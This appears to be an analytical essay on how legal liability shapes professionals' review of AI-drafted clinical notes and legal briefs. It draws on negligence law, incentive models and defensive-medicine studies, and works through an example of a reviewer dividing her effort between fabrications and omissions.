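# Liability-driven human review of AI outputs and what it misses

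## Why people review AI outputs and how the law holds them responsible

Professionals increasingly work from drafts written by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as clinical notes, legal briefs and decisions on benefit claims. A person reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The signer is usually responsible for the contents and may have to answer for the software's mistakes in court or before a professional regulator. Liability-driven review is the checking that people do mainly to avoid that outcome. It does not necessarily protect the patients, clients and citizens whom the documents concern.

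A doctor near the end of a clinic has perhaps a minute before her next patient to check a note written by an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. The note says that the patient, a man with a cough, had lungs that sounded clear, though she never listened to his chest. It also leaves out the repeat X-ray she wanted him to have in six weeks. Which error does she have more reason to look for?

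The missing X-ray is probably worse for the patient, because if the cough comes from a tumour, nothing will prompt anyone at the practice to look again. The invented examination is the more obvious danger for the doctor, because it appears above her name and the patient knows whether anyone put a stethoscope to his back. Nobody can tell from the page that the X-ray is missing. The omission can still lead to a lawsuit, since late diagnosis is a familiar ground for malpractice claims, but only if the patient turns out to be ill, connects the illness with this visit and can prove that the X-ray would have changed the outcome.

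The case is made up, but errors of this kind do happen. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, describes documentation mistakes that are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, had found scribes making such mistakes. Twenty-seven of these products were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

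### Who checks, and under what rules

Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that a quarter of British general practitioners (GPs) in a 2025 survey used generative AI in clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier. Of these users, 35% wrote documentation with it and 27% used it for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Ninety-five percent reported no professional training in using AI.

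The duty to check these outputs comes more from general professional rules than from any law about AI. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, has issued guidance that makes them "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI", according to the trade journal HSJ (2026). In guidance published in September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, advised clinicians always to check an AI result before basing a clinical decision on it, as they would with any other test.

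Lawyers have an older and clearer duty. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, regardless of who or what drafted it. Judges have punished lawyers under this rule for citations that a chatbot made up, and New York has drawn up a rule specifically for AI-assisted filings.

For officials who decide on benefits or visas, the pressure to review AI outputs comes partly from data protection law. Article 22 of the UK GDPR sets conditions on significant decisions that a machine makes alone, such as letting the person affected ask for a human to intervene. NHS Resolution also directs hospitals to this article. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including software for deciding on public benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning,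 explains that an amendment of July 2026 postponed those duties. They now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Until then, much of the pressure comes from ordinary liability, which extends well beyond medicine and law. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports that insurers are already changing how they judge the risk of architects who rely on AI.

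### Negligence

If the patient with the cough sues, he must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused him an injury, and that the injury amounts to damage that the law compensates. She breached the duty if her work fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful professional would have done in her place. The claim fails if he cannot prove all four elements.

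A patient who sues can easily establish duty, since a doctor owes it to every patient she treats, with or without AI. Breach is harder to prove. English courts use the test from *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. The test still applies when doctors use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's account of a statement by an expert legal group. NHS Resolution takes the same view but warns that no court has yet clarified how the test applies to care given with AI. It expects arguments over whether the clinician relied on the tool appropriately or stopped using her own judgement, and whether anyone disregarded the tool's known limitations.

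A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a right one, as Sánchez notes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example from thyroid medicine. A specialist sees a harmless cyst on an ultrasound image, but the AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Overruling the tool means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and bearing the consequences if the tool was right. Following it is the more cautious choice for the doctor but not obviously the better one for the patient, because it may lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care.

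*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a direct reply published in *Medical Law Review* in 2026, disputes that the law pushes doctors this hard toward following AI recommendations. It argues that a doctor who declines to defer is not automatically negligent, even when the tool outperforms the average physician, because the negligence standard concerns what a human decision-maker can reasonably understand and act on. Malpractice law also tends to protect doctors who follow customary practice, so the legally safest use of an AI recommendation is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway.

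Causation changes the answer to the opening question. No responsible body of doctors would defend recording an examination that never took place, so breach is easy to show. But a false note that the lungs were clear injures the patient only if someone acts on it, such as a colleague who reads it and decides against a scan. The omitted X-ray can injure the patient much more directly. In a pure negligence claim, then, the omission could well be the more expensive error, provided the patient discovers it. The invented examination still undermines the doctor's credibility in any dispute over the rest of the record, and it can bring her before a regulator even if the patient is well.

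An NHS hospital doctor will seldom pay damages herself. NHS Resolution considers claims far more likely against the treating NHS organisation than against the software's developer. Its indemnity schemes cover staff who used AI outside approved processes, as long as they did so for patient care in the course of their job. The schemes do not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS trusts also have a non-delegable duty, according to Clyde & Co, which means that a trust stays responsible for care even when it hands the task to someone else. GP practices "may still be liable" for claims that arise from AI transcription, according to NHS England guidance reported by Pulse, a magazine for GPs.

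The Medical Protection Society says NHS staff are "unfairly exposed" because the law does not clearly define AI systems as products, which leaves clinicians at risk of bearing all the legal responsibility for a defective system, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The society defends clinicians against claims, so it has an interest in the matter. American courts have had a similar difficulty and have hesitated to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object, according to *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Neel Guha and Michelle Mello.

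### Sanctions and discipline

Negligence law compensates people who have been injured, but court sanctions and professional discipline don't require an injury. Sanctions protect the court's own process, and discipline determines whether someone is fit to practise. A judge can fine a lawyer for an invented citation even if the other side spotted it the same afternoon, and a regulator can investigate a doctor over a false record that harmed nobody. The penalty also falls on the professional personally, since the indemnity schemes that cover damages for NHS doctors cannot protect them from suspension.

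Few cases have reached regulators so far. The GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, HSJ found. It closed six of the 2025 complaints after an initial screening and investigated the other two. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, its counterpart for nurses, had four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026 by early July.

### How much litigation there is

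Lawsuits over clinical AI are scarce as well. For the Stanford HAI brief, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injury from AI or other software. These include cases about ordinary programs and accidents outside healthcare. The count dates from early 2024, when AI scribes were less widespread than they are now. They expected plaintiffs to struggle to make such claims, let alone win them, partly because patients can see so little of how a model reached its output.

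NHS Resolution seems to have received the first English claims that name the use of AI in patient care as a possible factor. Sánchez reported the claims in October 2026, but the report is based on a single opinion article, "Six rules for doctors using AI", which the barrister Daniel Sokol published in the *BMJ* in September 2026 without external peer review. Sánchez does not give the number of claims, their outcomes or what went wrong. NHS Resolution gave no count in its September guidance either. It called AI "relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asked NHS bodies to report potential claims early. Some claims probably exist, but too little is known about them to infer which AI errors end in litigation.

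For scale, NHS Resolution received 15,236 new clinical claims of all kinds in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). In the same report, NHS Resolution acknowledges that claims can take many years to come in and represent only a fraction of incidents. A handful of AI claims in 2026 could therefore reflect very little harm or a great deal.

Doctors have begun to ask for legal advice about AI. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which serves about 95% of Canada's practising physicians, logged 46 cases between March 2023 and February 2025 in which members sought guidance or raised concerns about AI. That is some evidence of worry, though 46 cases is not many for two years and nearly all of the country's physicians.

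### What makes a review liability-driven

Liability-driven review is checking AI outputs mainly to avoid being sued, sanctioned or disciplined over them. Few people check for only one reason, so the definition depends on the main one. A rough test is to ask what the reviewer would stop checking, and what she would check instead, if nobody could sue or punish her.

A doctor who reviews for quality spends her minute on whatever is most likely to hurt the patient. In the cough case, that means asking what the plan was and whether the note contains it. Someone who reviews for regulatory compliance follows the steps a rule prescribes and keeps proof of it, whether or not those steps find errors. Review can also be purely for show. Sánchez points out that a clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

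Review done to limit liability can look identical to review done as good practice. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to document their reasons for following or overriding an AI recommendation, because the record will help if someone brings a claim. Sokol recommends much the same, but as good professional practice. Researchers could not tell from a hospital's log of such entries why the doctors wrote them. To isolate the effect of liability, they need settings where legal exposure changes and little else does.

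They also need to separate it from plain inattention. The invented lung examination is an error of commission, meaning the output contains something wrong, while the absent X-ray is an error of omission, meaning the output lacks something it should contain. To catch the omission, the doctor has to remember the visit independently of the draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make reviewers miss both kinds of error. Experiments have found it in radiologists both when prompts were wrong and when they were missing. A doctor may thus overlook the missing X-ray because the note looks finished, without thinking about liability.

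### The argument in four premises

The case against liability-driven review is that it directs scarce attention to the wrong errors. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Legal exposure changes what professionals do.
2. It moves them toward what they can be sued over more than toward what does harm.
3. Reviewers of AI outputs face the same incentives.
4. The failures they leave unchecked do substantial harm.

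None of these assumptions is safe. Indemnity weakens the first, at least in the NHS, unless people who will never pay damages still respond to the fear of a complaint or a hearing. The second depends on how much the errors a doctor looks for out of fear differ from those a doctor concerned with quality would look for. Both would look for a wrong drug name in a note, because it is easy to prove and dangerous to the patient.

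The third premise applies findings from older settings to a new one, where they fit imperfectly. When a frightened doctor orders an extra scan, somebody else usually pays for it, but reading an AI draft more closely takes her own time. The same fear might therefore lead her to read carefully, to sign quickly with a well-documented reason, or to avoid the tool. There is little direct evidence on this. Sánchez classes even the simpler idea that AI will increase defensive testing as plausible but untested.

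As for the fourth, the unchecked failures could be numerous and trivial. Claims data cannot show whether they are, because the data include only failures that led to a claim. Any estimate has to come from people who compared the AI drafts with what happened in the consultation.

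## Litigable errors, diffuse failures and a reviewer's limited time

Fear of lawsuits misdirects a reviewer only where the errors people sue over differ from the errors that do the most harm. Finding those cases requires knowing what a legal claim needs to succeed.

### What makes an error litigable

A litigable error is one that an identifiable person can prove, trace to a reviewer and win damages or a sanction for. A claim for damages has to meet five conditions:

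- The error has an identifiable victim.
- The victim's loss is large enough to repay a lawsuit.
- The victim can prove that the error caused the loss.
- The error breached a clear standard.
- A record ties the error to the reviewer.

A diffuse failure is a harmful loss of quality that fails at least one of these conditions. Typically the harm falls on many people in small amounts, or nobody can see or trace it, so claims are rare. The line between litigable errors and diffuse failures is blurred, since losses vary in size and standards vary in clarity. A sanction requires no injury, so the last two conditions are enough.

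American malpractice lawyers turn away many cases because the damages are too small. They usually work for a share of the award, so a small case can cost them more than it brings in. Shepherd (2014), in *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, surveyed 259 lawyers who mainly represented patients. Cases that ended in a jury verdict for the patient had cost about $97,000 on average to litigate. The median minimum damages the lawyers required to take a case were $250,000 with a 95% chance of success, $500,000 at 51% and $1 million at 25%. Their most common main reason for rejecting cases was low damages (39%), followed by unclear evidence of malpractice (29%) and unclear causation (19%).

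The dollar amounts are more than a decade old and reflect how Americans pay for lawsuits. Jackson Healthcare, a staffing company, also supplied the survey tool and some of the contact lists. But older research that Shepherd cites is consistent with the survey. Reviewers of 31,429 hospital records in New York judged that negligence had harmed about 1% of patients, and fewer than 2% of those patients filed a claim.

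Plaintiffs must also prove causation, which usually means showing a probability above 50% that the error caused the loss. Stanford HAI's brief on liability explains that to hold a software developer responsible, plaintiffs must show how and why the program made an error, not just that it made one. The brief adds that models perform differently for different groups of patients, so it is hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted an output for a particular patient.

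Standards are clearest for facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a legal case exists or whether a dose is within the recommended range. No comparable rule settles how much of a consultation a note should contain or which of three problems it should put first.

The record of a review matters because it can become evidence against the reviewer. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a paper on designing AI tools around doctors' legal situation, notes that medical documentation serves as evidence in malpractice cases. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of AI that explains its recommendations, reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom worried about how documenting that they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation would affect their liability. Such a record protects a doctor whose decision was right but helps the plaintiff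 if it was wrong. The worry is reasonable, though ten interviews cannot show how common it is.

### Four cases that test the distinction

Suppose a doctor approves an AI-drafted plan that includes an antibiotic for a patient with a cold. The drug won't work against a virus, may upset the patient's stomach, and adds slightly to the spread of resistant bacteria, which will harm people the doctor has never met. The prescription is in the record and guidelines advise against it, but there is no victim with a loss worth suing over. If the patient turns out to have a severe allergy, the same prescription becomes an ordinary malpractice case. Whether an error is litigable can therefore depend on luck after the reviewer has signed.

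A slightly wrong risk score is harder to catch and harder to sue over. Suppose software estimates the risk of a heart attack for 100,000 patients slightly too low, giving 9.6% where the true risk is 10.2%, and 500 patients fall below the threshold for a preventive drug as a result. Fifty of them later have heart attacks, ten of which the drug would have prevented, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the fifty patients can show only a 20% chance that the score caused his heart attack, short of the 50% he needs, so all fifty would lose. The doctors who approved the scores could not have seen the error, because 9.6% is a believable number for any one patient.

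The third case is a legal brief that omits a precedent the court is bound to follow. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in the courts, points out that a lawyer can check for errors of commission in a legal database but can find an omission only by redoing the work. Some errors of omission are also diffuse failures, but this one is not necessarily diffuse. It affects one client, the loss may be large, the lawyer signed the brief, and the opposing side has a strong reason to point out the gap. The client's main difficulty is proving that the judge would have ruled differently.

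A note can also be accurate but obviously vague, such as "Cough discussed. Follow up as needed." The next doctor loses a few minutes reconstructing the visit, repeats a test, or misses the concern that prompted the visit. The patient could hardly sue over the vagueness itself. But if he sues over something else, the note will do little to help the doctor's defense, so even a reviewer who cares only about liability has some reason to improve it.

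The table adds two simpler errors for comparison. "Visible" means that a reviewer can find the error by checking what is on the page.

| Error in the approved output | Visible | Litigable | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose | Yes | Yes | Severely |
| Invented citation that the other side spots the same day | Yes, with a database | Yes, for a sanction | Barely |
| Antibiotic for a cold | Yes | Rarely | Slightly, for many people |
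| Risk score that reads low | No | Hardly ever | Ten heart attacks in 100,000 patients |
| Omitted precedent | No | Sometimes | Possibly severely, for one client |
| Vague but accurate note | Yes | Hardly ever | Usually slightly |

Visible, litigable and harmful are thus separate properties, and a reviewer who knows one can infer little about the other two. Frameworks for assessing risk already treat them separately. Williams divides the risk of failure into how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Stanford HAI's checklist for hospitals covers the same factors and separately lists the likelihood that an injury would win compensation.

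*Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) compares 559 American federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Intellectual property was the most common subject of the opinions, at about 29%. Harm from negligent or intentional conduct made up 8%, and discrimination under 5%. The paper concludes that outcomes depend less on where AI has done harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. This supports the general distinction between litigable errors and diffuse failures, but it is weak evidence about medicine, because most American malpractice suits go to state courts and many settle without an opinion. The incident database probably misses many diffuse failures too, because someone has to notice a failure before reporting it.

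### A worse model with fewer lawsuits

The worst AI tools do not necessarily attract the most lawsuits. Michelle Mello, who wrote the Stanford brief with Neel Guha, expects that a poor model whose workings are opaque is likely to draw fewer lawsuits than a better model that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that an opaque algorithm caused the bad outcome. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports her view from a talk she and Guha gave.

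This is an expert's prediction, and the report gives no claims data for it. But an opaque tool could plausibly cause more injuries than a transparent one and still lead to fewer successful claims. If the opaque tool injured 40 patients and 1% of them could prove it, there would be 0.4 successful claims on average. If the transparent tool injured ten and 10% could prove it, there would be one. The prediction would fail if an opaque tool injured so many patients that it led to more successful claims despite the difficulty of proof.

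Opacity protects the developer more reliably than it protects the reviewer. Mello also expected that tools with a person in the loop may bring more liability for hospitals and clinicians, since lawyers can connect the error to how the person used the tool. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which Stanford HAI describes, cardiac screening software classified a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". His doctors followed that result, and he died weeks later. The court let the malpractice case go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the recommendation or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave doctors the final decision.

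Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, likewise expect patients to sue the doctor or the hospital because a defect in the software is so hard to prove. They also argue that an opaque tool gives the doctor a motive to agree with it. In their simple model, the tool is right with probability *p*. A doctor who overrules a correct recommendation bears a loss of *L*, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can share the blame with the manufacturer and bears only part of *L*. If she would bear half, following the tool is the safer choice whenever it is right more than a third of the time, and she can do that without reading anything closely. The model leaves out the possibility that a court punishes her for not checking, as the plaintiffs in *Sampson* wanted.

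### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists have a general theory of how people behave when they have several tasks and gain from only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept the opponents' reasoning, because an incentive also affects how a person with more than one task divides her attention.

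Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful or gives helpful advice. The builder puts effort *t*₁ into care and *t*₂ into punctuality, and the burden of this work to him, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total. His wage is *αx* + *β*, where *x* is measured punctuality, *α* is the bonus rate and *β* is fixed pay. Any bonus above zero rewards time spent on punctuality but not on care, so he spends no time on care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without care is worthless to the owner, so she does best to set *α* to zero and pay a fixed wage, even though she can measure punctuality and the builder would respond to the bonus.

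Liability gives reviewers of AI drafts a similar bonus, because they avoid claims when they catch fabrications. They mostly don't earn it by looking for diffuse failures. The homeowner can choose the bonus rate to suit her needs, but a hospital cannot reduce its reviewers' bonus to zero, and nobody designed the negligence law that creates it with the reading of AI drafts in mind.

The fixed wage works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and may even enjoy it up to a point. Within that limit, the builder does not care how he divides his time and is willing to follow the owner's wishes, so a small bonus can lead him to put all his effort into the task it rewards. A doctor reviewing a note does care where her effort goes, because she would rather not hurt the patient, whether or not anyone can sue her. A small legal incentive should therefore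 influence her much less than a small bonus influences the builder.

### Harms that damages leave out

The multitask model takes the rewards as given. The legal scholar Ariel Porat explains in *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011) why negligence law makes people pay for some harms and not others. The paper begins with the formula that American judges often use, explicitly or not, to decide whether someone was careless. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This is written *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of a loss and *L* its size. If a precaution costs 7 and prevents an expected harm of 10, skipping it is negligent. A person who must pay for the whole harm faces an expected bill of 10 and so prefers to spend the 7.

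This works only if the risks that make someone negligent are also the risks she pays for, a condition Porat calls the alignment principle. If damages cover only half the harm, her expected liability falls to 5, and taking the precaution the law requires then costs her more than ignoring it.

One of Porat's misalignments comes from the burden of proof. In his example, a hospital unit treats very ill patients whose average chance of recovery is 30%. When doctors there are negligent and a patient dies, the patient would more likely than not have died anyway. Families therefore rarely receive anything, although the negligence kills some patients. The same problem arises with the risk score above. Courts could correct it by awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the error caused the harm. Each of the fifty heart attack patients would then receive 20% of their loss, and the total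 would equal the losses from the ten heart attacks that the score caused. Wei and colleagues note that France, Italy and many American states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery, so the gap is narrower there.

Damages can also exceed the harm that negligence adds. Porat imagines two treatments that work equally well and cost the same. Each carries a 1% risk of harm, worth 50,000 for treatment A and 40,000 for treatment B, so the expected harms are 500 and 400. A doctor who carelessly chooses A makes the patient worse off by 100 on average, yet her expected liability is 500, because courts give her no credit for avoiding treatment B's risk. If she fears that she or the court may make a mistake, she might spend 150 to prevent an expected loss to the patient of only 100.

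Together, these two distortions produce defensive medicine. In Porat's example, a doctor can deliver a baby vaginally or by caesarean section, and the vaginal delivery is safer. If the vaginal delivery goes wrong, the parents will probably sue and may well win. A caesarean often causes small harms that patients do not sue over. It sometimes causes a serious one, such as reducing the chance of another child, but that harm appears years later and is difficult to trace to the doctor's choice. The doctor may therefore prefer the caesarean even though it is worse for the patient. For someone reviewing an AI note, an invented finding similarly carries a greater risk of a lawsuit than an omission, whose harm may appear years later and be difficult to trace.

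Other scholars dispute Porat's account of tort law. Mark Geistfeld argued that misalignment is the norm, pointing out that most wrongful death laws provide no compensation for the victim's lost enjoyment of life, even though the duty of care exists above all to keep people alive. *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), a reply in the same journal, questions whether the idea helps anyone understand tort law and leaves others to judge its value for economics. Neither objection affects the use of the idea here. Someone who thinks negligence law has good reasons to ignore certain harms can still expect reviewers to give those harms less attention.

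### Ten thousand drafts

An invented example shows how much the two goals can differ. A clinic produces 10,000 AI drafts. Twenty contain a fabrication, which does 10 units of harm on average, and 5% of fabrications lead to a claim. Three hundred drafts contain an omission. Each omission does 2 units of harm, and 0.05% of them lead to a claim. Without review, the fabrications do 200 units of harm and lead to one expected claim, while the omissions do 600 units of harm and lead to 0.15 expected claims.

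The reviewer has 2 units of effort to divide between looking for fabrications and looking for omissions. The share of each kind of error she misses is exp(−effort spent on it), so one unit leaves 37% undetected and two units leave 14%. She finds fewer errors with each extra unit, which is roughly how searching works.

If she wants as few claims as possible, she should shift effort towards fabrications until the last bit prevents the same number of claims on either side. With *x* units on fabrications, that means

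exp(−*x*) = 0.15 × exp(−(2 − *x*)),

which gives *x* = 1 + ½ ln(1/0.15), or about 1.95. Almost nothing is left for omissions. To minimise harm, she should solve 200 × exp(−*x*) = 600 × exp(−(2 − *x*)) instead. This gives *x* = 1 + ½ ln(200/600), or about 0.45.

| How she divides her effort | Fabrications | Omissions | Harm left | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1.15 |
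| Fewest claims | 1.95 | 0.05 | 598 | 0.28 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 294 | 0.42 |
| Least harm | 0.45 | 1.55 | 255 | 0.67 |

The reviewer who minimises claims works as hard as the one who minimises harm, but leaves more than twice as much harm. By her own standard she has done well, because she has cut expected claims by three quarters. Splitting review time equally requires no knowledge of law or medicine and comes close to the best result for patients.

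The gap arises because fabrications lead to twenty times as many claims per unit of harm as omissions do. The rate is 0.5% for fabrications (5% divided by 10) and 0.025% for omissions (0.05% divided by 2). The two goals would coincide only if 1% of omissions led to claims, rather than the assumed 0.05%.

The assumed claim rate of 0.05% for omissions would be right if one omission in forty caused a negligent injury and 2% of those patients claimed, as in the hospital research that Shepherd cites. The 5% rate for fabrications is harder to defend. It is higher than the share of negligently injured hospital patients who claim, so it suits errors that can bring a sanction or a complaint without an injury. If 0.5% of fabrications led to a claim, a reviewer who minimised claims would leave about 270 units of harm, slightly more than the minimum possible 255. The case against liability-driven review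 is therefore much stronger for invented citations than for errors that lead to a claim only if they injure someone.

The example also assumes that every claim costs the same. A lawsuit over a missed tumour can cost far more than a complaint about an invented lung examination, and when lawyers refuse small cases, the claims that go ahead are more likely to be large. If a claim over an omission cost twenty times as much as one over a fabrication, a reviewer who minimised her expected costs would split her time the same way as one who minimised harm.

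The claims-minimising reviewer does not care about patients at all, which is an unfair picture of most doctors. Suppose instead that she does care, but dreads a claim as much as 1,000 units of harm, which is more than all the errors in the 10,000 drafts cause together. She then puts about 1.24 units of effort into fabrications and leaves 337 units of harm. That is a third more than necessary, but far less than the 598 left by the reviewer who only minimises claims. She would have to dread a claim as much as 10,000 units of harm to leave about 520. A fairly weak professional conscience is therefore enough to remove most of the distortion, provided that the doctor knows omissions do more harm than fabrications. If she believes fabrications are the main danger, caring about patients won't help her find the other errors.

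When an insurer pays the damages, both kinds of claim cost the reviewer less. If both costs fall by the same proportion, a reviewer who thinks only of claims divides her effort exactly as before. One who also cares about patients gives their interests more weight because she has less to fear from claims. But she may also review less overall, since mistakes now cost her less. She still faces sanctions and discipline personally, and these tend to follow false statements more than omissions, so her remaining fear may be even more skewed toward false statements than before.

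The two searches, kept separate in the example so far, can overlap in practice. A doctor who compares a note with her memory of the visit can find an invented examination and a missing X-ray at the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for such complementary tasks. In their model, the best bonus for the measured task rises with *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder with more effort. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

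Suppose, in the example, that every unit of effort on fabrications also does half a unit's work on omissions. The reviewer who minimises claims then spends all her time on fabrications and leaves 248 units of harm, compared with a minimum of 207, so most of the gap disappears. How much this helps in practice depends on how she checks. Reading a note against a recording of the visit should catch both kinds of error, but looking up each citation in a database will never reveal a case left out of the brief.

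A defensive reviewer is also right to concentrate on the litigable error in settings where that error is dangerous enough. In the example, each fabrication would have to do 200 units of harm, a hundred times as much as an omission. That ratio is far-fetched for an invented lung examination, but not for an invented dose of a blood thinner compared with a missing line about the patient's sleep.

The analysis also assumes that two things stay fixed, one of which is the AI tool. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a developer who can respond to the law by changing the product. The tool in this model is less accurate for one group of patients, and doctors earn money by using it. As their liability rises, doctors first use the tool too much for that group, then too little. When liability is high, the developer supplies a version that is equally accurate for everyone, and doctors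 overuse it again because they are still paid to use it. The result is theoretical, but it means the threat of lawsuits might reduce errors before any reviewer sees the draft.

The other is the effort itself. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models people who are paid to check AI outputs. A final error occurs when the AI is wrong and the checker fails to notice, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q*(*e*) is the chance that effort *e* catches an error. The paper cites Bastani and Cachon (2025), who show that under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping checkers attentive can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate, because a checker who relaxes becomes less likely to let an error through. Better drafting software could therefore reduce the 2 units of effort as well as the number of errors.

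## What defensive medicine shows about fear of lawsuits

The reviewer who thinks only about legal claims is hypothetical, but health economists have spent about thirty years measuring how much the threat of a lawsuit changes what doctors do. Nearly all of this research concerns defensive medicine, which means ordering or avoiding care to reduce the risk of a lawsuit rather than to benefit the patient.

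Defensive medicine takes two forms. In positive defensive medicine, also called assurance, a doctor adds a scan, a blood test or a referral that the patient hardly needs, so that nobody can accuse her of missing something. In negative defensive medicine, or avoidance, she turns away risky patients or declines procedures that could go wrong. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of American research, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) point out that both forms can also harm people who are never involved in a lawsuit. Needless tests lengthen the queue for useful ones, and avoidance can deprive patients of valuable treatment.

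Avoidance is the harder form to study because hospital records list the operations that took place, not the ones surgeons declined for fear of a lawsuit. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* compares older Americans with torn shoulder tendons in different states. Surgery was about five percentage points more common in states with one kind of law that reduces liability, but caps on damages for pain and suffering made no clear difference. States differ in many ways besides their malpractice laws, so this only weakly suggests that surgeons operate more readily where they face less liability.

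### What doctors say about themselves

Most doctors say they practise defensively. *Do Doctors Prescribe Antibiotics Out of Fear of Malpractice?* (Panthöfer, 2016) cites a survey of 669 Pennsylvania doctors. A third said that liability often led them to prescribe more medication than their patients needed, and another 36% said they occasionally prescribed to avoid a lawsuit. *Defensive medicine among antibiotic stewards* (Tebano, Dyar and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 830 specialists in infectious diseases and microbiology from 74 countries. Of those who answered the question about their own prescribing, 85% admitted to some defensive behaviour.

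Answers like these cannot show how much care is defensive. "Some" covers both a doctor who did it once and one who does it every day. Only 618 of the 830 specialists answered that question, and those who worry about lawsuits may have been more likely to take part. A doctor who orders a scan both to help the patient and to protect herself may not know whether she would have ordered it if nobody could sue her.

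Doctors also have a stake in the results of surveys about defensive medicine. Sage and Underhill (2020) recall in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that whenever malpractice insurance became scarce or expensive in the United States, many medical societies warned that doctors would move away unless states made lawsuits harder to bring. A doctor who says in a survey that lawsuits distort her practice is supporting that campaign, whether or not she means to.

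### Patients who cannot sue

A better test compares patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, made this comparison in the American military's health system. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue for negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their spouses and children can. Soldiers can also sue if they are treated at a civilian hospital.

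Comparing soldiers in the two kinds of hospital would not be enough, since military hospitals may simply run differently. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the families to measure that difference. Suppose that families, who can sue anywhere, receive 3% less care in military hospitals than in civilian ones, while soldiers receive 8% less. The 3% reflects the type of hospital, and the remaining 5% is the estimated effect of legal immunity. (The 3% and 8% are invented.)

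Hospital closures provided a second test. Frakes and Gruber's online appendix lists fifteen military hospitals that closed during the study, mostly in rounds of base closures. Many soldiers nearby then went to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue without having chosen it. In areas that lost a hospital, soldiers' care became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to the care of other patients.

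The study covered hospital admissions from 2003 to 2013. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that under both approaches, spending on patients who could not sue was about 5% lower. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Most tests cost little compared with a hospital stay, so doctors can cut testing substantially without saving much money overall.

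Frakes and Gruber call their evidence on spending "suggestive", and the size of the effect depends on the method. For emergencies and other conditions that cannot wait, the estimates in their appendix range from about 2% to 4%. When they include children and older patients, the range is roughly 4% to 13%. All of these estimates are in the same direction, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one calculation.

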